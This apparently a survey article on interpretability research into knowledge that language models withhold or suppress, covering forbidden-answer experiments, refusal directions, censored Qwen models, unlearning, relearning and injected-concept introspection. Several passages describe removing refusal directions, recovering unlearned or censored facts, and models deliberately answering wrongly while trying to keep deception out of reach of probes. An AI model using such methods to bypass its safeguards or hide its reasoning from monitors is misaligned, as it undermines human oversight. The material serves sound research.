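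*Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own states with probes on other models' states. On complete test sets, probes on the model's own states were only slightly better at predicting whether it had answered a factual question correctly, and no better for mathematics. Such probes may mostly detect which questions are hard. This objection applies less to *Inside-Out*, whose probe had to rank different answers to the same question.

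None of these comparisons shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. To find out, researchers have to change the state and measure the effect on the output. In letter counting, they could shift the state along the probe's direction from 1 to 2 and see whether the logit of "2" rises more than that of "3". If it doesn't, they could repeat the test with the late components removed. An effect that appears only in the second test would be good evidence of suppression, while no effect in either test would suggest that the model does not use the count.

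## Models told or trained to withhold what they know

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing what the model should withhold. If the model gives the right answer under one instruction but not under another, they know it can produce the answer, so they can look for what kept it from doing so.

### Forbidding the right answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told the chat version of Llama-2 to answer truthfully in one word, but never to use a forbidden word. The model then completed statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The forbidden word was the right answer, "California", in one version of each prompt and a wrong answer, such as "Florida", in others. On average, forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold, enough to reduce a 90% chance of giving that answer to less than 1%. The researchers kept only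 facts for which the odds fell at least a hundredfold, so the average overstates how well the model obeys in general.

The model's new answer was usually its next-best candidate that wasn't a variant of the forbidden word. If its top four words had been "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" would typically produce "Tennis". The instruction seems to have lowered the ranking of the right word and its variants while leaving the leading wrong answer in place. This is the clearest case so far of a model selectively suppressing an answer it could otherwise give.

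To find the parts responsible, the researchers split the final residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLPs and the input vector. They took a run in which the right answer was allowed and replaced one component's output with its output from the run that forbade the answer. Later components could not respond to the change, so this measured only direct effects. They then ranked the components and replaced increasingly large groups of them, starting with the most suppressive. Replacing the top 35 (28 heads and 7 MLPs) lowered the right answer's odds as much as replacing all 1,057. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, 36 and 34 were enough. Some of the remaining components suppress the answer further and others raise its odds, but their effects roughly cancel.

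The 35 components do not all work the same way. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for other heads, and their weights tended to suppress whatever word they attended to. Like head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, the main suppressor heads attended more to the forbidden word when the model predicted it as the answer. But the top head gave it 57.1% of its attention, and another of the 28 heads gave it only 0.04%. The researchers could not fully explain what directs the attention of even one of these heads.

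One head also attended to "California" when that word was not forbidden. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model gave the correct answer to the bridge question, "California", a probability of 96.3%. When the researchers described the model as an assistant "from California", that probability fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the normal outputs of three suppressor heads and four MLPs raised the probability of "California" to 94.3%. So suppression can hide a correct answer that no one asked the model to withhold. But the researchers designed this failure by hand, and they did not find a similar one in the 70-billion-parameter model, which they studied less closely.

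*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tracked forbidden words through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered 2,500 questions that each had an obvious one-word answer, with and without an instruction not to use that word. It used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word was initially unlikely (probability below 0.2) and in 44% when it was initially very likely (0.8 or more). The logit lens showed the word's probability rising in the late layers. The probability peaked around layer 25 of 28 and then fell when the model followed the instruction, but kept rising when it didn't. The logit lens can therefore reveal late suppression when we know it is happening.

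Direct logit attribution showed how the last layer contributed to the forbidden word's logit on questions where the word had been very likely:

| Outcome | MLP | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Model disobeyed | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Most of the difference came from the MLP raising the word less, and only 0.4 came from the heads lowering it more. Someone who looked only for negative contributions would have missed most of the effect.

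Naming a word can also make it more likely. In 27% of the cases where the model disobeyed, the instruction had raised the word's probability. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a similar rebound in most of nine open models, especially when related text followed the instruction. They trace it mainly to 15 to 20 heads, concentrated in the middle layers, where some heads suppress the word and others amplify it. But their comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, so part of the rebound may come from mentioning the word rather than forbidding it.

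### Does the probe detect suppression or mention?

The same problem affects *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026), which studies whether forbidden concepts remain inside a model that obeys. The title refers to a 1987 psychology experiment in which telling people not to think about a white bear could make the thought more prominent. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment" in five versions. One had no added instruction, and one asked the model to include a white bear. The other three each prohibited one thing: mentioning a white bear, alluding to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or mentioning flowers.

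The researchers trained probes to score each concept's presence from 0 to 1. Forbidding a concept by name raised its score compared with prompts that left it out:

| Positions that the probe read | Layer with the largest increase | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens for the concept | 4 | 0.810 |
| Average over all positions | 1 | 0.632 |
| The last position only | 3 | 0.278 |

We would expect these increases if the probe mostly detected that the prompt mentioned a white bear. They peaked in the first few layers, and they were largest at the mention itself and smallest at the end of the text. Asking the model to include the concept produced higher scores than forbidding it, so Ramnauth and Scassellati do not claim to have found the human effect in its strong form.

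The indirect version addresses part of this objection. It didn't name the white bear, yet the concept's score rose by as much as 0.529, peaking in the last layer, so the probe wasn't responding only to the name. But a description of a white bear still evokes the concept, regardless of the instruction that comes with it. A better control would include the same description without the prohibition.

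Forbidding the concept did make some difference. At the last position, the score faded in later layers when the model had to avoid the concept, but stayed high when the model had to include it. The replies were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that didn't mention it. For example, a model forbidden to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, so the concept may persist without helping the model avoid it.

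This is weak evidence about hidden knowledge in any case. The prompt supplied the concept, so the model was not withholding something it had worked out, and the probe detected the concept.

### Told not to think about aquariums

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models can control what they represent. Claude models were told to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey measured how closely the residual stream aligned with a vector for that word, using only the tokens of the copied sentence and not those of the instruction.

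Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, though even then the representation was usually slightly above the level for unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, when the model was told to think about the word, the representation fell to baseline by the final layer and had practically no effect on the output. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Statements that mentioned the word in a positive or negative way, without an instruction or a reward, produced a much smaller difference or none.

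Two replications in 2026 found the same ability in open models. One covered 14 models with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size. The other covered 25 models and added a baseline with no instruction about the word. When told not to think about a word, almost every model represented it at the baseline level, not below it. There may have been little to suppress, since a sentence about a crowded bus gives a model no reason to represent bread. A harder test would use a concept that the sentence brings up.

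In the second replication, linear probes detected the concept in nearly every "think" trial and missed it in most "don't think" trials. The concept was no stronger than usual in those missed trials, so the misses don't show that the model can evade monitoring.

One objection is that the model may only be representing its task. To follow "don't think about bread", it plausibly has to track something like "avoid bread", which it may store differently from the ordinary concept of bread. The probe would then miss information that is present in another form. A strong signal under "think about bread" may also mean that the model is tracking the instruction rather than deliberately adjusting its internal state. Researchers could train a new probe to identify the avoided word using only the model's states while it copied the sentence. If the new probe succeeded, the first one had missed information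 about that word.

Keeping an irrelevant word at baseline is also easier than hiding information that the model is using. In the first replication, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B deliberately answered some questions wrongly, under instructions to keep any signs of deception out of their internal states. The instructions did not reduce the performance of a probe for deception.

### The refusal direction

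Developers also train models to withhold things even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied refusals in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers calculated a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average internal state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

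The refusal direction acts more like a switch than a negative head. It makes the model start its reply with a refusal, so the model never gets to the answer. The logit lens might show "I" or "Sorry" as the likely first word, but not necessarily what the model would have said otherwise.

Later research complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control it. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse, so a model may represent a request as harmful and still comply. Refusal can also affect self-reports. For some older Claude models, versions trained not to refuse did better on Lindsey's introspection tasks.

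*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) reports tests of whether information a model refuses to give can still be read from its internal states. The researchers asked three chat models questions that such models often refuse, such as a country's average IQ, and got around the refusals to obtain answers. They then trained probes to predict these answers from the model's internal states after a neutral sentence such as "This document describes France". For the IQ question, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the models' answers exceeded 0.8 in every model. Some probes trained on versions of the models from before they learned to refuse also worked on the chat versions. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that training models to refuse keeps them from expressing this information but doesn't remove it.

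But "knowledge" is too strong a word for these answers, because many are stereotypes or guesses about things that no one can measure reliably, and the researchers did not check whether they were true. As with letter counting, the probe could also have computed the answer itself, for example from a country's wealth and region.

### When a familiar name switches off "can't answer"

Models also learn to decline questions when they don't know the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the invented name Michael Batkin. When the text was not formatted as a conversation, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it apologised and said it could not find a record of Batkin.

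The conversation format activates the "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Unfamiliar names activate these features further. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model correctly reply "Basketball".

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features. Turning up the "known answer" features made Haiku name a seemingly random sport for Batkin. Turning them down in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical", as if the model were unsure. Haiku also made a mistake without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Some "known answer" features were active, apparently because the model recognised the name, and turning them down eventually made it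 decline to answer.

The opposite mistake would be a form of hidden knowledge. If the model had learned a fact but the name was not familiar enough to turn off the "can't answer" features, it would answer that it didn't know. The Jordan experiment shows that this could happen, but not how often it does. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with normal activity, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues therefore think they have found only part of the mechanism.

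A model that replies "I can't help with that" may lack an answer or may be withholding one. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two cases in three chat models and three further-trained versions. They used closely matched prompts, such as requests for information about a fictional person and about a real private individual. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most alike, and the differences between them became clearer in later layers.

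In that same layer, a probe trained only on safety refusals identified knowledge-based refusals with 80–86% accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge-based refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. A tool that detects refusal in general may therefore fail to show whether the model knows the answer.

### Censored models

Models from Chinese developers offer a more natural test, because their training makes them withhold facts about politically sensitive topics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests two Qwen3 models with 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refused or made false claims, but occasionally answered correctly. To measure how much they revealed, the researchers compiled over 1,500 facts from an uncensored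 model's answers and had a different model check them.

The researchers collected ten replies to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The smaller Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts under ordinary questioning and 73% after further training on general examples of honesty. The examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the model must already have learned these facts. Other methods, which changed the prompt or the model's internal states, generally helped too. The two best prompting methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers.

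Some methods may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Further training on ordinary chat data also increased truthfulness, as did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. These results suggest that the original training tied the censorship to a fairly narrow set of situations. They do not show which components were responsible, or whether those components lowered the scores of true answers or raised the scores of false ones.

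The models were good at recognising their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as if another model had written it, the censored model judged its truthfulness almost as well as an uncensored model did. As in *Inside-Out*, a model could judge an answer better than it could produce one. Asking the model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate worked less well, and the smaller model said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. These results exclude partly true answers, which would have been harder to classify.

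The researchers trained linear probes on pairs of identical statements about unrelated subjects. In each pair, one statement followed a user's request for accurate information and the other followed a request for inaccurate information. In the smaller model, the probes did about as well as asking the model to judge the answer, but in the larger model they did worse. The probes take less compute to run, but they revealed nothing that careful questioning would have missed. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break internal states down into features, and found no evidence that these helped recover the censored facts.

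Questioning worked so well partly because the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones that the models always refused. The withheld facts were therefore never completely hidden. The smaller model may never have learned the remaining 27% of the facts, or it may still have been withholding them. Researchers face the same ambiguity when they test whether unlearning has deleted a fact.

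## Unlearning and whether knowledge is deleted or silenced

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private information about a person or facts that could help someone make a weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the relevant texts would be the surest way to remove it, but this is very expensive for a large model, so developers continue training the finished model instead. Some methods lower the probability of the unwanted answers, some reward replies such as "I don't know", and others scramble the model's internal states on the unwanted subject. Most also train the model on other material to preserve its other abilities.

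*Position* (2026) argues that people overuse the term "unlearning" and reserves it for methods that produce a model approximately equivalent to one retrained without the texts to be forgotten. It classes methods that fall short of this as suppression or editing, though they may still be useful. Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model about the targeted facts and counting its correct answers, which can't show whether the knowledge was deleted or only silenced.

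### A network small enough to check

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied the difference in a network so small that they could calculate what each input contributes to each output. The network receives 16 numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is present 10% of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. An encoder squeezes the 16 numbers into four, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original 16:

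h = E·x

output = ReLU(U·h + b)

Here x is the input, h contains the four numbers, and E and U are tables of weights. The list b contains one constant, called a bias, for each output. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Sixteen features have to share four dimensions. In the main experiment, the researchers placed features A and B in opposite directions on the same axis, so B's score rises when B is present and falls when A is present. When only A is present, B's score is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the network can output the two features separately.

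The researchers then trained the network to keep B's output near zero while still reconstructing the other features. At first they trained only the decoder and the biases, keeping the encoder fixed. This pushed B's score below zero and left A's output unchanged, whereas deleting B's direction from h would have removed A as well and more than doubled the error for A. In the invented example below, a feature of strength 0.5 changes B's score by 0.5, and training has lowered B's bias from 0 to −0.8.

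| Input | B's score after training | B's output | Output with the old bias restored | Output using the score's absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A only | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Neither | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The output is zero in every row, but the score is still highest when B is present. Restoring the bias makes this difference visible in the output again. Taking the absolute value also raises the output from zero, but the output is then largest when only A is present.

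The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the probability that B's output is higher for a random input that contains B than for one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means the ranking is mostly backwards. Across 100 networks, AUROC averaged 0.505 after training. It rose to 0.815 when the researchers restored the bias and fell to 0.159 when they used the absolute value.

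The recovery was incomplete. With the threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Part of this limit existed before the suppression, since a similar group of networks had an AUROC of about 0.85 at that stage. The shared axis carries only the difference between A and B, so A at 0.3 looks the same as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3.

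On inputs containing B, the absolute value worked almost as well as the old bias, with an average squared error of 0.229 compared with 0.223. On inputs without B, its error was 0.912, compared with 0.0014 for the old bias. A test using only inputs containing B would have missed this difference. Recovery therefore has to be selective, with the right answer gaining more than matched wrong ones.

An output can also become much smaller without losing information. With a smoother function in place of the ReLU, training reduced B's output to about a twentieth of its former size, but AUROC stayed at 0.85.

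### When training weakens the representation

The results changed when the encoder could learn too. In 30 networks, the encoder's vector for B shrank from length 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the old bias now gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe on h fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Both results suggest deletion, but a more flexible probe still reached 0.722, down from 0.931. Adding a little noise to h reduced that probe to chance, so the remaining signal was faint.

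Most of the shrinkage came from training the other outputs. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's output, B's vector still shrank to 0.0025. When they also removed B from the inputs, the vector did not shrink at all. B interferes with the reconstruction of the features that share its four dimensions, so a network that no longer has to reconstruct B can reduce its error by shrinking B's vector.

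The researchers do not claim that unlearning works the same way in language models, and they could restore the bias only because they had saved its old value. But their network shows that when an output is silent, the underlying signal may be almost intact, barely detectable, or anywhere in between.

### Answers that return in language models

The most convincing evidence of silencing in language models comes from answers that return without further training. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B facts about 200 invented authors, then trained the models to reply "I don't know" to questions about two of those authors. Qwen's score on those questions in English fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100. Its internal states had changed mainly in the later layers, which suggested that the earlier layers might still be retrieving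 the facts.

To test this, the researchers measured how unlearning other authors shifted the model's internal states, then applied a correction that reversed the shift. This restored about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The correction came from questions about other authors, so it could not have contained the missing answers. A general push towards answering probably doesn't explain the result either, because correct answers had to match details of an invented life. Random corrections of the same size helped much less. A correction computed from English questions also recovered some answers in the four other languages tested. However, the researchers tuned the correction's strength on the test questions, so the percentages are closer to a maximum than to a typical result.

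Developers can also try to silence knowledge by clamping features, which means holding them at fixed values while the model runs. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) clamped sparse-autoencoder features related to biology. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, this made the model switch from the right option to a wrong one in 91 cases, some of which may be the same question with its options reordered. They then searched for a small change elsewhere in the model's internal state that would restore the right option while the clamp stayed on. They found one in all 91 cases, and in 90 when they also prevented the search from moving the clamped features.

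The result clearly shows that clamping these features does not block the answers. It is weaker evidence that the model still knew them, because the search targeted the right option from the start. A similar search might have produced a wrong option just as easily, and the recovery would then be no more selective than the absolute value in the toy network. Repeating the search with each wrong option as the target would test this.

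In a related experiment on refusals, Cui and colleagues found that most of the recovery came from the part of the internal state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Someone who monitored only the autoencoder's features could therefore miss the recovery.

### An answer that the logit lens misses

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared three versions of a small Llama model. The original had learned about all the invented authors, another had never seen the ones to be forgotten, and a third had unlearned them. The researchers copied internal states from the second or third version into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell:

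erasure at a layer = drop with the unlearned model's state / drop with the never-trained model's state

A value of 0 means the unlearned model's state supports the answer as well as the original model's does, and a value of 1 means it supports the answer no better than the state of a model that never learned the fact.

For one question, whose answer was "historical fiction", patching in the never-trained model's layer 13 state lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299. Patching in the unlearned model's state lowered it by only 0.299, so erasure was 0.23 (0.299/1.299). The logit lens indicated complete erasure at the same layer. Averaged over the layers that mattered, erasure was 0.801 according to the logit lens and 0.209 according to patching. The researchers think unlearning changed how the model represented the fact, so that the output matrix could no longer decode it directly but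 the original model's later layers still could.

In this example, one interpretability tool clearly misses knowledge that another finds, but the researchers chose it as an illustration. The logit lens is usually right. Across 60 models, half of which had trained on the facts, it distinguished the two halves with an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.971 for patching.

Some unlearning methods do more than suppress a model's answers. One model trained to say "I don't know" had an average erasure score of 0.076, while models produced by two other methods scored above 0.8. However, the researchers cap the score at 1, so it can't distinguish deletion from broader damage.

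### What relearning proves

A more common test is to retrain the unlearned model briefly and see how quickly the knowledge returns. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that a single round of unlearning was usually easy to reverse. With one method, accuracy on the material to be forgotten fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, and returned to about 77% after retraining. Repeated unlearning often damaged the model's other abilities too, sometimes permanently. The researchers found only one case in which forgetting seemed both permanent and limited to its target.

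But in the single-round tests, they retrained the model on the same texts it was meant to forget, so some of the recovery could have been new learning. Retraining on other texts can also mislead. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that predates the fictional authors in their test. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, and its accuracy on unseen questions rose significantly. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model guess, so a model that had truly forgotten the authors could still seem to remember them.

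Prompts can also supply information. Feng and colleagues estimate that an optimised 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, more than the roughly 1,430 bits in the answers that such a prompt seemed to recover in an earlier study.

Researchers can test whether an unlearned model is recovering old knowledge or learning it anew by comparing it with a model that never had the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical in both languages, so it appeared to no longer know Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned much faster. A new network that had learned to imitate the same English-only model had no such advantage.

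The difference must come from something that remained in the weights. That could be intact knowledge of Korean or only features that make Korean easier to learn, since either would have the same effect.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, looked for traces of individual facts in a small Qwen model. The model learned invented facts, then partly forgot them while it trained on others. In one comparison, the model had seen the same names and answers but not the link between them. In another, it had learned a wrong answer to the same question. The model learned a fact faster if it had learned that fact before, while learning a wrong answer first gave no clear advantage. Familiarity with the names or the question therefore can't explain the faster learning.

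Relearning a forgotten fact took only about 18% fewer training steps than learning a completely new one. The forgetting was also incomplete, so the model was still somewhat biased toward the right answers before it relearned them. This was ordinary forgetting, not deliberate unlearning.

When retraining on unrelated data brings back a forgotten fact, the network is less likely to have learned it anew. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless data can revive forgotten content in language models. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied this effect in two-layer networks whose weights are simple enough to read. Each network learned to recognise several patterns and then unlearned one. Two common unlearning methods left the weights for that pattern almost unchanged. Retraining on only the other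 patterns restored detection of the forgotten one to 80% in 46% of runs with one method and 83% of runs with the other.

The weights moved almost exactly back along the path they had taken during unlearning, which suggests that the detection rate rose because the old pattern had returned, not just because the networks output "yes" more often. A third method trained a new network to imitate the old one on permitted data only, and the forgotten pattern never came back in this test.

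A model may also recover an unlearned answer by reasoning. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model can often reconstruct a forgotten fact from related ones. For example, a model that has forgotten that Carol is Anna's grandmother can still work it out if it knows that Beth is Anna's mother and Carol is Beth's mother. The paper proposes removing enough supporting facts to break every chain that leads to the forgotten one.

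### Slower recovery and removable parts

Newer methods make recovery slower. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) restricts unlearning to the parts of the model that most affect the unwanted ability. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered average accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 62.1% to 38.9% while preserving 95.8% of general performance. The ability generally returned more slowly than after older methods, but it still returned with enough retraining.

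Training a new network to imitate an unlearned model works better in small-scale tests. In the experiments with English and Korean, the new networks relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model never trained on it. The disadvantage is the computation needed to train another network. Damaging the unlearned model's weights with noise and then repairing them by imitation takes less. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as full retraining did, with 60–80% of the computation.

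Developers can also plan for removal before they train a model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method developed with the company AE Studio. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, only the virology neurons learn from it, and developers can delete them later. In tests, deleting them removed the model's ability in virology about as well as leaving virology out of the training data. The ability was also about as hard to relearn, whereas unlearning done after training was easy to reverse.

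Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and the tests measured only how well models of up to 5 billion parameters predict text. Some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

GRAM could help researchers test interpretability tools by letting them compare the same network with and without a body of knowledge. If a probe still detects the knowledge after researchers delete the neurons that store it, the probe may be computing the answer itself. Researchers could also keep those neurons, train the model not to discuss the subject, and see which tools still detect the knowledge.

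## Reports of injected concepts that fade in the last layers

Researchers testing an unlearned model often can't be sure what it still contains. Concept injection avoids this problem because they put the content into the model themselves while it runs. They then ask the model whether it notices anything.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* introduced the method. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal state after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. This gives a steering vector, a direction that makes the concept of bread more active when added to the residual stream. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its neural activity and would do so on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

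Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when Lindsey added the vector roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before naming the concept. This rule excludes cases where a model starts talking about bread and infers the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. Injection also didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

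Lindsey judged the models by their replies, so a model that registered the injection internally but answered "no" would have counted as a failure.

### A "yes" that appears and then fades

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for such cases in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They added a steering vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a short scripted exchange explaining the experiment, then removed the vector before asking whether the model detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could detect one only through what its attention heads read from the earlier positions.

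The model almost always answered "no". The average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. A tester who could only sample replies would need about 39,000 from each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The logit lens gave a very different result. With an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48, well after the last layer the researchers had altered. The gap between runs with and without an injection was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% in the injected runs. That probability then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The pattern was similar across the prompts the researchers tried.

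The figure near 100% may be inaccurate because the lens can misread a layer. The researchers also counted the Chinese word 是 as a "yes", but it can also mean "is", the last word in the model's input. The gap between the two kinds of run is better evidence because both ended with the same word.

The researchers next added a document to the first exchange. It explained how a transformer's earlier internal states can influence its later ones, and it quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" in the model's actual output then rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

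### Sensitivity or willingness to say "yes"?

A document claiming that models can introspect might simply make a model readier to say "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates this willingness from the ability to tell two situations apart. It measures the ability, called sensitivity, as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

The hit rate is the share of "yes" answers when there was an injection, and the false positive rate is the share when there was none. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A d′ of 0 means the model answers "yes" equally often with and without an injection.

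| | False positive rate | Hit rate | z(false positive rate) | z(hit rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.2% | 0.3% | −2.88 | −2.75 | 0.13 |
| With the document | 0.8% | 39.9% | −2.41 | −0.26 | 2.15 |

The model became better at detecting injected concepts, as well as more willing to say "yes". If d′ had stayed at 0.13, a rise in false positives to 0.8% would have come with a hit rate of only about 1.1%.

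The calculation is only illustrative, because d′ normally describes counts of answers and these are average probabilities over nine concepts and ten versions of each steering vector. The rates are also so low that rounding matters, and the true d′ without the document could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.27.

It also describes only the output, so the document might have stopped the last layers from blocking a "yes" or strengthened the signal before it reached them. A separate test suggests that the document did at least some strengthening. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine, and used the logit lens to read its choice at layer 62, just before the drop. The document raised the information this choice gave about the concept from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of the 3.17 needed to identify it perfectly.

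The model was much better at identifying some concepts than others. With the document, it picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the right answer, but also 43% of the time overall. It almost never picked "cats" or "bread".

### Controls and other models

To check for a general bias, the researchers injected the same vectors and asked 34 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with clear answers, but by up to 25.8 points on four questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With several of the documents, the probability changed more on these four questions than on the one about injected thoughts, so some of the effect may come from uncertainty. Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

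The length of the document can't explain its effect. Filler text, an article about gardening and a history of introspection in psychology were about equally long, but accuracy reached only 57% with the best of the alternatives, compared with 70% for the explanatory document. (Accuracy here is the average of the shares of right answers with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.)

The wording of the question mattered at least as much. When the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with the meaningless filler. A tester could therefore have found the effect by changing the question, without looking inside the model. But this question is easier, because a concept can be salient without the model detecting the injection. Accuracy was also no lower when the researchers falsely told the model that they had retrained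 its weights, so it apparently couldn't identify what kind of change they had made.

Two larger models gave conflicting results:

| Model | Accuracy without a document | Accuracy with the explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

In the larger Qwen model, other documents helped about as much, so the explanation itself may not have caused the improvement. In Llama, the document raised false positives to 97%. The accuracy figure implies that Llama said "yes" on only about 73% of injected trials, so with the document, an injection made "yes" less likely. All three models showed a drop in the final layers, so the drop is a more reliable finding than the document's benefit.

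### Switching off a default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, arrives at its answer. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and left each concept's vector in place while the model replied. The model detected the injection on 38.2% of trials on average, with no false positives. Detection varied by concept, from every trial for garlic to none for silk.

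The researchers broke the outputs of the MLPs down into features and found two groups that affect the answer. "Gate" features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, push the answer towards "No" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers" are most common just after the injection layer. Each responds to a change in a particular direction, and some are specific to a subject, such as features for geological terms that respond to "granite". Together, the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers make the gates less active.

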